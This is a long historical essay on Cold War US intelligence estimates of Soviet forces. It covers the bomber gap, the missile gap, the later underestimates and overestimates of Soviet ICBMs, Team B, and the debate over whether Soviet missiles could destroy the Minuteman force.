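The July U-2 flights photographed nine long-range bomber bases, and there were no Bisons at any of them, according to the CIA's own history of the program (CIA 1992). This contradicts one popular account, in which the flights at first made the scare worse because a U-2 photographed 30 Bisons at one base on 9 July and analysts multiplied that number by the number of Soviet bomber bases. The forecast of 400 Bisons was also four months old by then, so it cannot have come from U-2 film. Some Bisons may have been standing at Fili or Ramenskoye, which might be how the story started, but neither was an operational base.

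The photographs refuted the Air Force's claim that the Soviets already had almost 100 Bisons, but they were much weaker evidence against the official estimate of 40. The same history therefore goes too far in claiming that they ended the controversy over Soviet bomber strength. The March 1956 estimate listed about 25 home bases for long-range bombers, and the nine that the U-2 had photographed were roughly a third of them. If each base with Bisons had about 20, and the nine were a random sample, the chance of missing every Bison base would be about 8 percent for 100 Bisons at five bases and 40 percent for 40 Bisons at two. The flights were not random, since the planners were looking for Bisons, but the photographs still count more heavily against the larger number.

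They also showed only where aircraft were in July 1956, not how many the Soviets would build by 1960. Many of the people who wrote estimates never saw the film. The CIA's security office allowed few people to see it and kept U-2 information out of the agency's publications. This helps explain how, six months after the flights, the agencies could forecast 800 heavy bombers.

### How the figures came down

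Analysts tracked deliveries from Soviet factories and lowered their forecast when fewer bombers appeared than they had predicted. In May 1957 the CIA's estimates office counted 35 to 45 Bisons and 30 to 40 Bears in Soviet units, about a third of the expected force. The previous year's estimate had predicted about 90 Bisons and 130 Bears by the middle of 1957. The office's memorandum, *Desirability of Interim Revision of Estimate on Soviet Heavy Bomber Strength* (1957), conceded that the shortfall called the forecast of 800 into question.

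The office nevertheless recommended against an immediate correction. It saw some signs that Bison production was at last increasing, and it expected much better evidence within a few months. It also doubted that it should publish a new bomber forecast separately from the rest of the annual military estimate, and called the subject "critical and contentious". The old forecast therefore stood for another six months.

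In November 1957, the CIA's *Main Trends in Soviet Capabilities and Policies 1957-1962* (1957) finally lowered the forecast to between 400 and 600 heavy bombers and tankers by 1960. The agency completed a study of the Bison factory, *Production of Bison Aircraft at Moscow/Fili Airframe Plant No. 23* (1958), in May 1958. That December the next annual estimate, *Main Trends in Soviet Capabilities and Policies, 1958-1963* (1958), cut the 1960 figure to between 100 and 200. The president's son John Eisenhower compared the two annual estimates for the White House in *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, and noted the new judgment that the Soviets had probably decided, within the past year or so, against a rapid build-up of their existing heavy bombers. In 1960 the Fili factory was still making slightly fewer than two Bisons a month, by the CIA's count.

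### The airpower hearings and the American fleet

The estimates caused the most political trouble in 1956. Senator Stuart Symington, a Democrat with presidential ambitions who had been the first Secretary of the Air Force, held three months of hearings on American airpower. According to Arms Control Wonk, the hearings concluded that the Soviet Union already had more B-52-class bombers than the United States and would gain strategic superiority in the air between 1958 and 1960 unless the Air Force got more money. General Curtis LeMay, who commanded the American bomber force, testified that the Soviets would be stronger from 1958 and might then feel they should attack. Congress gave the Air Force more than Eisenhower had requested.

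The bomber gap cannot explain the fleet of more than 2,000 B-47 medium bombers, although popular accounts often credit it with the whole American bomber fleet, including the B-52s. The B-47 was in service by 1953, two years before the air display, and most of the B-47 fleet was part of the rearmament that followed NSC 68 and the Korean War. As early as January 1948, a presidential commission had called for 120 more bombers than President Truman thought wise.

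The scare had more influence on the B-52. Shortly before the Air Force alarmed the Senate in 1956, the goal was 17 B-52s a month, and the factories were making about six. Charles Wilson, the Secretary of Defense, called for 20. Time's *Defense Airplane Slowdown* reported that a year later Wilson said intelligence had overrated Soviet production and cut the goal to 15. Three extra planes a month for a year would have added 36 aircraft, about 5 percent of all the B-52s the Air Force eventually bought, and the factories were so far below the goal that they may not have built them. But the goal of 17 may already have been partly a response to the displays of 1955, so the full effect could have been larger. The scare probably sped up the B-52 program and enlarged it somewhat, but the Air Force had wanted a large fleet of jet bombers before the Bison appeared.

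The U-2 had the opposite effect on spending. The White House used its photographs to turn down Air Force requests for more B-52s, but it couldn't tell Congress why. In November 1956, the CIA began to provide lower figures for Bison production without identifying the source. Some members of Congress suspected that the Air Force had inflated the old figures to get more money, while others suspected that the White House had lowered the new ones to limit spending.

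### Soviet deception or American self-deception?

The fly-past was probably a deception, and it worked for a few months. But it can't explain a forecast of 700 or 800 aircraft, and there is little sign that the Soviets continued the deception. In May 1957 the agencies checked several of their estimates, including the one on bombers, for signs of Soviet deception. They thought it unlikely that deception had inflated their count for mid-1956, because the Soviets had passed up easy ways to push it higher. Much of the latest evidence had led the analysts to lower their figures, and the Soviets could easily have hidden or altered that evidence.

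The check was less convincing for the 1960 forecast. The CIA acknowledged that the Soviets might be building a few bombers slowly to make Americans expect many more. It thought this unlikely, reasoning that the Soviet Union needed a powerful intercontinental force, would have to rely on bombers for years, and would therefore build them. The forecast rested on the same argument, so the check could not have exposed the mistake. The agencies partly recognized this problem, writing that they could not rule out self-deception, to which the Soviets might have contributed.

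Most of the error was self-deception in this sense. No one had to lie, although the Air Force had an obvious interest in high numbers and the Army, which competed with it for money, in lower ones. The estimators had assumed that Soviet leaders wanted a large bomber force, and for two years they treated slow production as a delay. The Soviets apparently never thought the Bison good enough, and by the late 1950s they had decided to concentrate on missiles instead, a possibility the estimators had listed in March 1956 as one reason their forecast might be wrong.

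## 1957 to 1961: the missile gap

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a version of the R-7, a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. American intelligence soon expected the Soviets to build a large force of these intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). In early 1960 it predicted that they would have 140 to 200 ready to launch by the middle of 1961, but they had only four by then. Politicians called the expected Soviet lead the "missile gap", and it became an issue in the 1960 presidential election.

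The missile gap grew out of the bomber gap. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, by Bird and Bird, reprints a 1983 chapter in which the journalist Fred Kaplan argues that when the forecast of 500 Soviet bombers proved wrong, the Air Force changed "bombers" to "ICBMs" and kept the number. This preserved the belief that Moscow wanted a large force for attacking America.

### Five estimates

In December 1957, about ten weeks after Sputnik, the US intelligence agencies judged in a special estimate, the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957), that the Soviet Union would probably have "up to 10 prototype ICBMs" in service between mid-1958 and mid-1959. It could then have 100 about a year later, and 500 "about two or at most three years" after the first ten, or between mid-1960 and mid-1962. A briefing paper from that month, the CIA's *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles* (1957), shows that the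 agencies had until recently expected the first missiles in 1960 or 1961.

The figures of 100 and 500 were estimates of Soviet capability rather than forecasts. But the agencies also judged that the Soviet Union would seek a substantial force "as rapidly as possible", so many readers must have taken 500 as the forecast. The drafters admitted in a footnote that they had "arbitrarily defined" a substantial force as 500 missiles. They then knew of four launches from the new Soviet test range, two of which had put satellites into orbit. The Joint Staff's intelligence chief doubted that flight tests of a specific ICBM had begun.

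By February 1960 the agencies no longer believed the Soviet Union had a crash program, and they had started counting launchers instead of missiles because a missile in a warehouse was no immediate threat. *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, which the State Department has since published, projected "on the order of 140–200 ICBMs on launcher in mid-1961". The Air Force agreed about 1961 but expected much faster growth after that, to 640 launchers by mid-1963, compared with 350 to 450 in the main text.

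That August the agencies could not agree on a single forecast. *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, another estimate in the State Department's published records, sets out three possible Soviet programs, with 200, 400 or 700 launchers by mid-1963. Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, chose 400, the Air Force chose 700, and the Army and Navy chose 200. An internal CIA history by Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, which Bird and Bird also reprint, counts 36 dissenting footnotes.

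The next estimate, the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), put the Soviet force in June 1961 "in the range of 50-100 operational ICBM launchers". Three months later, the agencies cut that to 10 to 25 in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*. The table gives each estimate's count of Soviet launchers for mid-1961, except the figure from the main text of the last estimate, which is for September 1961. The August 1960 figures come from a CIA memorandum, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

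| Date of estimate | Main text or CIA director | Air Force | Army and Navy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | 500 possible between mid-1960 and mid-1962 | Same | Same |
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | About 140 |
| August 1960 | 150 | 200 | 50 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | At least 120 | "A few" |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | About 50 | No dissent |
| *Actual number* | *4* | | |

The June 1961 figure was the most embarrassing of these because it estimated how many launchers the Soviets already had. Even its low end was more than twelve times the true number. The September figure was also somewhat high, but the agencies were now forecasting well. They expected 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963, and according to Parkinson and Potter there were 91.

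### What the agencies knew and what they inferred

Howard Stoertz, who had worked on the estimates, reviewed the episode for the CIA in 1968. In his summary, preserved in the CIA's file on the missile gap, he agreed with Sherman Kent's note of February 1961 that the agencies had good evidence on Soviet tests but almost none on production or deployment. They therefore had to infer the size of the force indirectly.

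The analysts began with what Soviet industry could make. In June 1961 they estimated that one large factory could build 10 to 15 ICBMs a month at its peak. That would give 200 to 300 by the middle of the year, leaving 125 to 200 for the armed forces after tests and space launches. Nobody had found the factory, although the analysts had narrowed the search to a few large plants, probably in Kuybyshev. The calculation put no real limit on the size of the force, because a second factory could double it.

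The analysts then asked how many missiles Soviet planners would want. They calculated that about 50 launchers could destroy the 25 largest American metropolitan areas, and that 200 could severely damage most American bomber bases and the less protected missile sites. They acknowledged that they had to use American criteria for how much damage an attacker would want to inflict, a practice known as mirror-imaging. They also had a report that Khrushchev had privately told allied officials that 300 missiles would be enough to destroy the United States. They therefore concluded that Khrushchev was building towards several hundred launchers.

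Khrushchev's public boasts also affected the estimates. In February 1959 he announced that the Soviet Union had organized mass production of ICBMs. According to Parkinson and Potter, a CIA paper accepted this as fact in June 1959. In August 1960 the agencies still thought series production had probably begun in early 1959, although they had no direct evidence of its rate. The Army objected that it saw no sign of more missiles than the test program needed. Soviet deception therefore probably did more harm here than in the bomber gap, where its effect soon wore off.

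Stoertz blames the overestimate mainly on the expectation of a smooth, rapid build-up. The tests showed a powerful and reliable missile, and gave little sign that the Soviets might have trouble deploying it. The estimators also decided that the Soviets could be deploying missiles even though there was no firm evidence of it.

That was a fair point about launch sites in 1960, since American aircraft had photographed only a small part of the country. It was much weaker for tests, because Kent was confident that the agencies had detected virtually every successful ICBM launch, and there had been surprisingly few. In August 1958 Dulles told Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the American Atlas missile, that the Soviets had tested only six ICBMs. In Convair's experience, a missile needed at least 20 tests before it was ready, so Lanphier concluded that the CIA must be missing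 some. Kaplan recounts that an interagency committee looked for the missing tests and found none, and that over the following months Dulles and his staff reluctantly concluded that the estimate was wrong.

The agencies gave up the idea of a Soviet crash program largely because testing was slow. In November 1958 a panel of outside experts expected 20 to 30 more tests by the following July. By late August the Soviets had carried out only 15.

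But the forecasts came down less than the evidence warranted. Roland Inlow, a CIA missile analyst, used American experience to estimate that a program of 500 missiles would need many factories and hundreds of thousands of construction workers, perhaps half a million. A project that large should have left signs even in areas that no aircraft had photographed, but the analysts had found none. In August 1960 Dulles still chose the forecast of 400 launchers by mid-1963. Stoertz writes that the estimators meant to make "relatively gradual adjustments". Because the starting figure rested on a footnote rather than on good evidence, there was little reason to adjust it gradually.

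### The Air Force and the Army

In June 1961 the Air Force expected the Soviet Union to have 850 launchers by mid-1964 and 1,450 by mid-1966. It believed that Moscow sought world domination and would want clear military superiority first, and it took Soviet secrecy as a sign of how much the missiles mattered. The intelligence agencies had examined about 100 suspected locations, rejected most of them and confirmed none. The Air Force thought it had reasonably good evidence on six areas and suspected about 20 more. Its intelligence chief wrote that if some of these proved to be mistakes, "undoubtedly others will be identified to replace them", which meant that no search could refute the estimate.

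According to Kaplan, intelligence officers at the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American bombers and long-range missiles, went further, claiming in briefings that the Soviets had hidden missiles in barn silos and medieval monasteries.

In June 1961 the Army and Navy were almost exactly right about the size of the Soviet missile force. They argued mainly that the Soviets usually built a prototype of the operational launch site at the test range before or while building the real ones. No such prototype had appeared until 1960, so they doubted that any real sites were working yet. They were wrong about one site, at Plesetsk in northern Russia, but right that there was no large force. The Army had also complained in 1960 that the other agencies dismissed negative evidence as insufficient, which led to "unrealistic over-estimation".

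As in the bomber gap, the Air Force stood to gain from high figures, and the services competing with it for money stood to gain from low ones. Kaplan reports that officials discounted the Navy's figures in particular, because its intelligence chief had for years refused to believe that the Soviets had an atomic bomb. This was understandable, but it meant that the best estimate got the least attention. The Army and Navy had also come to their low figures late. Kaplan dates their forecast of only 50 missiles for mid-1961 to the February 1960 estimate, but they accepted about 140 in that estimate and moved to 50 in August.

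The State Department's intelligence chief, Roger Hilsman, wanted the June 1961 estimate to include the largest force the evidence did not rule out, which he put at 200 launchers. He gave 75 to 125 as the probable number. Both figures were too high, but he kept the worst case separate from the probable one.

### Why the Soviet Union deployed so few

The R-7 was a good space rocket but a poor weapon. It weighed about 500,000 pounds, was roughly twice the size of the Atlas, and could travel long distances only by rail. Crews could not leave its liquid propellant in the tanks for long, so they had to fuel the missile shortly before launch. Each missile needed storage for at least five railway tank cars of propellant, as well as guidance equipment on the ground near the launcher. The Soviets could not easily put the missile in a protected underground site.

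In September 1961 American intelligence agencies concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few R-7s and to develop a smaller missile, which Americans called the SS-7. Its fuel could be stored in the missile. In October 1960 an SS-7 exploded at the test range before launch, killing Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the commander of the Soviet missile forces, and many others. Testing resumed in early 1961. By then American analysts were observing the SS-7's first tests and construction for it, and some mistook these for signs that the Soviets were deploying the R-7.

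The Soviet Union built a large missile force in these years but aimed most of it at Europe. In September 1961 the agencies counted 250 to 300 launchers for missiles with ranges of 700 to 1,100 nautical miles, nearly the same as their earlier estimate. Their estimates of the missiles that threatened American allies were therefore quite accurate. Those missiles were smaller and easier to deploy than intercontinental missiles, and the Soviets had tested them in large numbers.

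### Corona and Penkovsky

The CIA's first reconnaissance satellites, called Corona, dropped their exposed film back to earth in a capsule. The first fully successful mission came in August 1960, after more than a dozen attempts. Bird and Bird write that it produced more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined. The pictures were much less sharp than the U-2's, but they covered far more ground.

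In the same month Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, made contact with the CIA and the British. He first met their officers in April 1961. According to a CIA report of 16 May, he believed that the missile gap was a hoax and that Khrushchev wanted people to believe in a huge ICBM program when there was practically none. But he warned that the Soviet Union would eventually have many missiles.

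The June estimate appeared three weeks after that report. A footnote mentions recent reports from secret sources that senior Soviet missile officers had called claims of hundreds of ICBMs "idle talk". But the agencies still estimated 50 to 100, and they still believed that Soviet missiles had been ready at a site called Polyarnyy Ural since about January 1960. Parkinson and Potter write that the Soviets had abandoned construction there in 1959.

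There were some good reasons for the delay. Penkovsky was reporting what other officers had told him, and a Soviet agent sent to mislead the West might have told the same story. Satellite photographs could show that one suspected site was empty, but ruling out a large force required photographs of most of the places where it might be. Clouds and failed missions slowed that down. The agencies also revised their estimates through formal reviews. In a 6 September memorandum published by the State Department, intelligence officials wrote that 50 to 100 was "probably too high", but that there had been no formal change.

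By September the agencies had good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be, and the only launch complex they thought might be working was Plesetsk. The June figure implied 10 to 15 working complexes. If there were ten, each with an even chance of being in the covered areas, and analysts could recognize any complex they saw, they would expect to find about five. The chance of finding no more than one would be about 1 percent.

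The estimate of 21 September ended the dispute for everyone except the Air Force. Four days later the columnist Joseph Alsop, who had done much to publicize the missile gap, reported the new figures in the *Washington Post*.

### Sputnik, the Gaither report and the 1960 election

Sputnik frightened the American public more than it did President Eisenhower. According to Ryan and Keeley's *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, Eisenhower's staff secretary, Andrew Goodpaster, later recalled that the president had worried about a Soviet satellite for at least three years and saw Sputnik mainly as evidence of what Soviet missiles could do.

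In November 1957 a committee that Eisenhower had appointed under Rowan Gaither, a former head of the Ford Foundation, gave him a secret report on how the country could survive a nuclear attack. The committee warned that by 1959 Soviet ICBMs might be able to destroy SAC's bombers on the ground. It recommended many more American missiles, better protection for the bombers and a national system of fallout shelters, at a cost of about 44 billion dollars over five years. Eisenhower rejected most of the spending, but details of the report reached the newspapers within weeks.

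Kaplan writes that in 1958 Eisenhower asked Goodpaster to find out what had happened to the bomber gap. Goodpaster learned how many of the bomber estimates had rested on assumptions about factories, and this strengthened Eisenhower's resistance to the new missile estimates. Even so, his administration started or sped up about a dozen strategic weapons programs after Sputnik. The search for Soviet missile sites also led to the U-2 flight that the Soviets shot down on 1 May 1960, which wrecked a summit in Paris two weeks later.

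Democrats did not believe Eisenhower's assurances. Stuart Symington, who had led the airpower hearings in 1956, got much of his information from Lanphier. Congress heard mostly the Air Force's figures, and when the official forecast of Soviet missiles fell in January 1960, senators suspected a trick. Thomas Gates, the Secretary of Defense, explained that the agencies now looked at what the Soviets intended to do instead of what they could do. Lyndon Johnson, the leader of the Senate Democrats, demanded to know why the "yardstick" had changed. Dulles told congressional committees that the agencies had better evidence. This was partly true, but he could not show them the photographs.

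John Kennedy began warning of a missile gap in 1958 and made it part of his 1960 presidential campaign. Critics have since accused him of making a claim he knew was false. He received intelligence briefings as a candidate, but they cannot have told him that the Soviets had only four missiles, because nobody in Washington knew that. The official forecast was still 150 Soviet launchers by mid-1961, and in 1958 the United States had planned to have 65 Atlas missiles by then. On those figures there would have been a gap. Kennedy could fairly be blamed for ignoring America's large lead in bombers and for expressing more certainty than the evidence allowed.

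### McNamara, Gilpatric and Ellsberg

On 6 February 1961 Robert McNamara, Kennedy's new Secretary of Defense, told reporters at a background briefing that there was no missile gap. He thought he was speaking off the record, but newspapers reported the story the next day. The White House denied that he had reached any such conclusion, and Kennedy said it was too early to judge. McNamara later said he had gone through the reconnaissance photographs himself. He was right that there was no gap, but the formal intelligence estimate did not reflect this until seven months later.

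The Kennedy administration waited until October 1961 to dispute the missile gap publicly. Khrushchev had spent the summer threatening to end Western rights in Berlin, and American officials wanted to show him and their allies that they knew he was bluffing. On 21 October, Deputy Secretary of Defense Roswell Gilpatric told a group of businessmen in Virginia that American forces could do at least as much damage after a Soviet surprise attack as the Soviets could do by striking first.

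Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, helped draft the speech while he was an analyst at RAND, a research institute that worked mainly for the Air Force. Kaplan explains that from 1959 RAND's analysts received only Air Force estimates, so few knew that the Army and Navy disagreed. They thought they were being cautious when they tested their conclusions against an attack by 150 Soviet missiles.

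In his memoir *The Doomsday Machine* (2017), Ellsberg describes a visit to SAC headquarters in August 1961, when its commander, General Thomas Power, believed that the Soviets had about 1,000 ICBMs. The next month Ellsberg learned that they had four. He told his colleagues at RAND that the missile gap was about ten to one in America's favor, but most of them did not want to believe him. For years they had studied how to stop a Soviet surprise attack on SAC, but the Soviet Union had not built the force to carry one out. Ellsberg thought this should have made them question their view of Soviet aims, but it mostly did not.

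Ellsberg's figure of four is hard to match with the documents. The agencies' September range was 10 to 25, which also supports his argument, and Parkinson and Potter write that analysts firmly identified Plesetsk as an R-7 base only in 1962. Ellsberg may have heard an informal count of the launchers that analysts thought they could see, or he may have remembered the later figure.

### Why 1,000 Minuteman missiles?

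The Minuteman was a small, solid-fuel American ICBM that crews could keep ready to fire in an underground silo. Eisenhower's last plans provided for about 540. In March 1961 Kennedy raised the number to 600 and doubled production capacity. In late September, within days of the estimate that ended the missile gap, McNamara recommended about 900. He eventually fixed the total at 1,000.

In a 1967 speech in San Francisco, McNamara said that the Soviets had very few ICBMs in 1961 but could have built many more, and that the United States had to insure against that. He conceded that the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans. The September estimate gives his argument some support. The agencies thought the Soviets could add 100 or even 150 launchers a year from about 1963. Added to the 75 to 125 launchers forecast for that year,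 this would have meant roughly 475 to 725 by mid-1967.

But the agencies also wrote that a program on that scale would require major construction within the next year, and that they expected to detect it. Satellites had made waiting much safer than it had been in 1957. The government could have kept its new production capacity in reserve, ordered a few hundred missiles, and bought more if the Soviets started to build. It would have lost some time, because silos take years to plan and build, but it already had bombers and submarines.

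The other main explanation is political. In *The Best and the Brightest* (1972), David Halberstam describes a meeting at which Kennedy's advisers argued that about 450 missiles would be enough. McNamara agreed, but when Kennedy asked him why he was requesting 950, he replied that it was the smallest number he could take to Congress "without getting murdered". The Air Force wanted far more, and Power is said to have asked for 10,000. Kennedy had also campaigned on the claim that the country had too few missiles, which made it awkward to cut the program as president.

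Halberstam's story is secondhand, and McNamara had reasons in 1967 to present his decision as prudent. But the two explanations are compatible, since uncertainty about Soviet plans can explain why he wanted some margin.

Politics better explains why the margin was so large. The false estimates still mattered after the agencies withdrew them, because three years of alarm had convinced Congress that a force of a few hundred missiles would be dangerously small.

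### Did exposing the bluff lead to Cuba?

In May 1962 Khrushchev decided to put nuclear missiles in Cuba. Some historians trace the decision partly to Gilpatric's speech. Khrushchev had been able to threaten Americans with weapons he did not have because they believed in the missile gap. Once they stopped believing in it, he needed real missiles that could reach the United States, and the new ICBMs were coming slowly. He had plenty of medium-range missiles, which could reach American cities from Cuba. The plan called for 40 launchers there. The Soviet Union had 38 ICBM launchers at home, so the plan would have roughly doubled the number of land-based launchers within range of American targets.

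The timing fits only loosely, since seven months passed between the speech and the decision. Khrushchev had other motives. The United States had backed an invasion of Cuba in April 1961, and he had good reason to expect another attempt. He resented the American missiles in Turkey, close to the Soviet border. In his memoirs he put the defense of Cuba first, though he added that the missiles would have helped equalize the balance of power.

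The American lead gave Khrushchev a reason to act with or without Gilpatric's speech. He knew how few ICBMs he had, and he could read in the newspapers about the American build-up that was leaving the Soviet Union further behind. The speech probably added to the pressure on him by making his weakness public. His own boasts had helped to create the American lead, because they had persuaded Americans to build more missiles against a force that he did not have.

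## 1962 to 1983: the Soviet missile build-up, first underestimated and then overestimated

American intelligence agencies overestimated the Soviet missile force until 1961, then underestimated it for most of the 1960s. In October 1963 they forecast that the Soviet Union would have 400 to 700 ICBM launchers by 1969. It had nearly 700 by mid-1967 and 1,527 by October 1972, compared with 1,054 in the United States. In the 1970s analysts had the number of launchers right, but they overestimated the accuracy of Soviet missiles and thought Soviet military spending was growing about twice as fast as it was.

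### Why the agencies expected the Soviet Union to stop

The Soviet ICBM force stayed at about 209 launchers from 1963 to 1965, while the United States added hundreds of missiles. In a 1965 interview with *U.S. News & World Report*, McNamara said that Soviet leaders had concluded they had lost the race in numbers and were not trying to build a force as large as the American one. Garthoff recounts that the intelligence agencies had written in 1964, without dissent, that they did not expect the Soviets to try to match the total number of American missiles and bombers, and that they repeated this for four years, though the Air Force objected mildly in 1966.

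The analysts reasoned that a few hundred protected missiles were enough to deter an attack, and that Soviet leaders would not want to provoke the United States into building more. Garthoff finds this hard to understand, because the United States, which also wanted mainly to deter an attack, had decided it needed more than 1,000 ICBMs. Mirror-imaging had helped inflate the bomber forecasts of the 1950s, but here it would have led to a better forecast.

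| Date of estimate | Forecast of Soviet ICBM launchers | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| October 1964 | 400–700 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| October 1965 | 500–800 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| October 1966 | 800–1,200 by mid-1976 | 1,601 |
| October 1967 | 1,000–1,300 by 1972 | 1,527 |

These figures are Garthoff's, except for the 1972 count, which comes from the CIA's *Soviet Forces for Intercontinental Attack* (1972). Forecasts for the next year or two were accurate, because satellites could photograph silos while the Soviets were still building them. Beyond that, analysts were guessing how much the Soviets would decide to build, and they raised their guess only a little each year. In 1976 the CIA reviewed its record and concluded that its analysts had underestimated the political, institutional and, probably most of all, military pressures to keep building.

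The low forecasts did little direct harm. A government memorandum of about 1968, published by the National Security Archive, estimated that Soviet retaliation could kill 80 to 100 million Americans, compared with 25 to 35 million in early 1965. A better forecast would have warned officials sooner, but more American missiles would have done little to protect American cities. McNamara had to retreat publicly. He had promised a lasting lead of three or four to one, and a newspaper story, *Russia Rushes ICBMs, U.S. Studies Own Pace*, noted that he now promised only a "substantial" advantage. The forecasts did more harm in the 1970s, when critics used their failure to argue that the agencies habitually played down the Soviet threat.

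### Wohlstetter's 51 predictions

The most influential of these critics was Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist who had made his name at RAND. In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), he attacked the common belief that the United States always exaggerated Soviet plans and then armed itself to meet the exaggerated threat. He collected 51 predictions of Soviet ICBM, submarine-launched missile and bomber deployments from the Defense Secretaries' annual statements to Congress. Each prediction gave a range for a later date, and Wohlstetter compared its low, middle and high figures with what the Soviets had deployed by then. Deployment exceeded the middle figure in 49 cases and the high figure in 42.

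This was a better method than citing anecdotes, and it leaves little doubt that officials underestimated these forces. But the result is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because the 51 predictions were not independent. Each year's statement covered the same forces as the last, so a single mistaken belief, that the Soviets would stop short of the American total, could produce many wrong predictions. An unbiased forecaster making 51 separate judgments would almost never be low on 49 of them, but if the predictions rested on only three judgments, one for each type of weapon, all three would be low by chance one time in eight.

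Critics also objected to Wohlstetter's choice of years and weapons. The predictions he studied began after the belief in a missile gap had been discredited, which left out the two most famous overestimates. They also covered only launchers and bombers, although officials had badly exaggerated other Soviet weapons in the same decade. George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's former science adviser, described those exaggerations in The New York Review of Books in March 1979.

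His main example was the antiballistic missile (ABM), an interceptor meant to shoot down incoming warheads. The Pentagon thought the Tallinn system, a network of Soviet air defenses, was an ABM system, but the CIA gradually concluded that it could stop only aircraft. According to Garthoff, estimates in the late 1960s raised the possibility of up to 7,000 Soviet ABM launchers. The Soviets built only one ABM system, around Moscow, and a 1974 agreement limited it to 100 launchers.

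Kistiakowsky's other example was the SS-9, a large Soviet ICBM. In 1968 the Soviets began testing a version with three warheads. Melvin Laird, who became Secretary of Defense in January 1969, said there was "no question" that the Soviets wanted to be able to destroy American missiles in a first strike. The Pentagon's research director told senators that by about 1975 SS-9s could destroy all but 50 or so of the 1,000 Minutemen. That would have required MIRVs, warheads that one missile can send to separate targets. The SS-9's warheads could not be aimed separately, and the Soviets did not test a MIRV until 1973.

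The CIA had doubted that the SS-9 carried MIRVs, and officials put pressure on the agency. Garthoff reports that in June 1969 Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, asked the agency's director to reconsider. The analysts changed the wording but kept the finding. A few months later Laird's office persuaded the director to delete a passage saying that the Soviets could not expect to attack the United States without suffering unacceptable retaliation. The State Department restored the passage as a dissent.

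Kistiakowsky also overstated his case. He wrote that the Soviet threat had rarely turned out worse than the official worst case, but the ICBM build-up repeatedly did, and later in the same essay he conceded that American intelligence had underestimated it for several years. Each man was right about the weapons he counted. In the 1960s the agencies expected too few Soviet missiles and too many Soviet missile defenses, so a study of either alone would have found a consistent bias.

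### Team B

By the mid-1970s, several members of a board that advised the president on intelligence thought the official estimates understated the Soviet threat. They proposed that outside experts write a competing estimate from the same secret data. William Colby, the director of the CIA, refused, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed in 1976. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the main panel, known as Team B, which studied Soviet objectives. Two smaller panels studied missile accuracy and air defenses.

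An outside check was reasonable after the failures of the 1960s. But the organizers wanted people who already took a darker view of Soviet aims, so the exercise could only make the estimates more alarming. Team B concluded that the Soviet Union was preparing to fight and win a nuclear war, and that it might expect to gain enough superiority within ten years to challenge the West directly. These conclusions soon leaked to the press.

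Garthoff, who had once worked on such estimates, judges that nearly all of Team B's criticisms were wrong. The panel expected about 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but there were 235. It predicted a mobile ABM system that the Soviets never fielded. It denied that the needs of the civilian economy were holding back Soviet weapons programs, although Soviet leaders had just cut the growth of military spending. It also worried about a new method of tracking submarines without sound, and treated the lack of evidence that the Soviets were developing one as ominous.

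### Could Soviet missiles destroy the Minuteman force?

The alarm was mainly about American missile silos. In the mid-1970s the Soviets began deploying MIRVs on missiles large enough to carry many warheads. By the end of the decade, many American experts expected that the Soviets would soon be able to destroy about 90 percent of American ICBMs with a small part of their own force. The United States could not field replacements until the mid or late 1980s, and people called the years in between the "window of vulnerability".

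Everything depended on accuracy. Analysts measure it by the circular error probable (CEP), the radius of a circle around the target within which half of the warheads land. If a warhead destroys a silo whenever it lands within a distance *r*, the chance that one arriving warhead succeeds is about

1 − 0.5ˣ, where *x* = (*r* / CEP)².

Because the ratio is squared, a modest error in the CEP makes a large difference. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Pavel Podvig, 2008) compares the American estimates with the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a Soviet official who kept data on missile tests. In 1977 the Soviets began testing improved versions of their MIRVed missiles. American intelligence put their CEP at 220 to 280 meters, but the Soviet figure was 350 to 400. The missiles they replaced had a CEP of about 700 meters.

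The table gives a rough calculation for an attack with two half-megaton warheads on each of 1,000 silos. It uses Podvig's assumptions that each missile has an 85 percent chance of working and that a silo can withstand a pressure of 1,500 pounds per square inch. A warhead of that size would have to land within roughly 340 meters of a silo to destroy it.

| CEP | Where the figure comes from | Silos destroyed |
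|---|---|---|
| 220 m | US estimate of the improved missiles, high accuracy | About 900 |
| 280 m | US estimate of the improved missiles, low accuracy | About 790 |
| 400 m | Soviet data on the improved missiles | About 560 |
| 700 m | Soviet data on the earlier missiles | About 240 |

The top two rows are close to the agencies' estimates in the early 1980s that such an attack would destroy 75 to 80 percent of the silos then and about 90 percent by the middle of the decade. The lower rows overstate the Soviet missiles' capability, because the tests covered only 6,300 kilometers and a real attack would have had to cover 8,000 to 9,000. Podvig's own calculation, which allows for the mixture of missiles in service, shows that in 1991 the Soviet force barely reached the capability that American intelligence had attributed to it a decade earlier. His conclusion that the force could "never" have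 destroyed most of the Minuteman force is therefore slightly too strong, but there was no window of vulnerability in the years when Americans feared one.

Team B was not the main source of this error. In 1973 the agencies had already predicted a serious threat to Minuteman by 1982. After Team B's challenge, they lowered their estimate of the earlier missiles' CEP from about 470 meters to 400. This was a small change, and the original figure was already too favorable to the Soviets. The larger mistake came after the 1977 tests. Podvig thinks analysts mistook the improved versions for the new generation they had expected in the 1980s, and credited them with the accuracy expected of that generation. The Soviets did not decide to develop missiles with a CEP of 220 meters until 1983, and deployed them in 1988.

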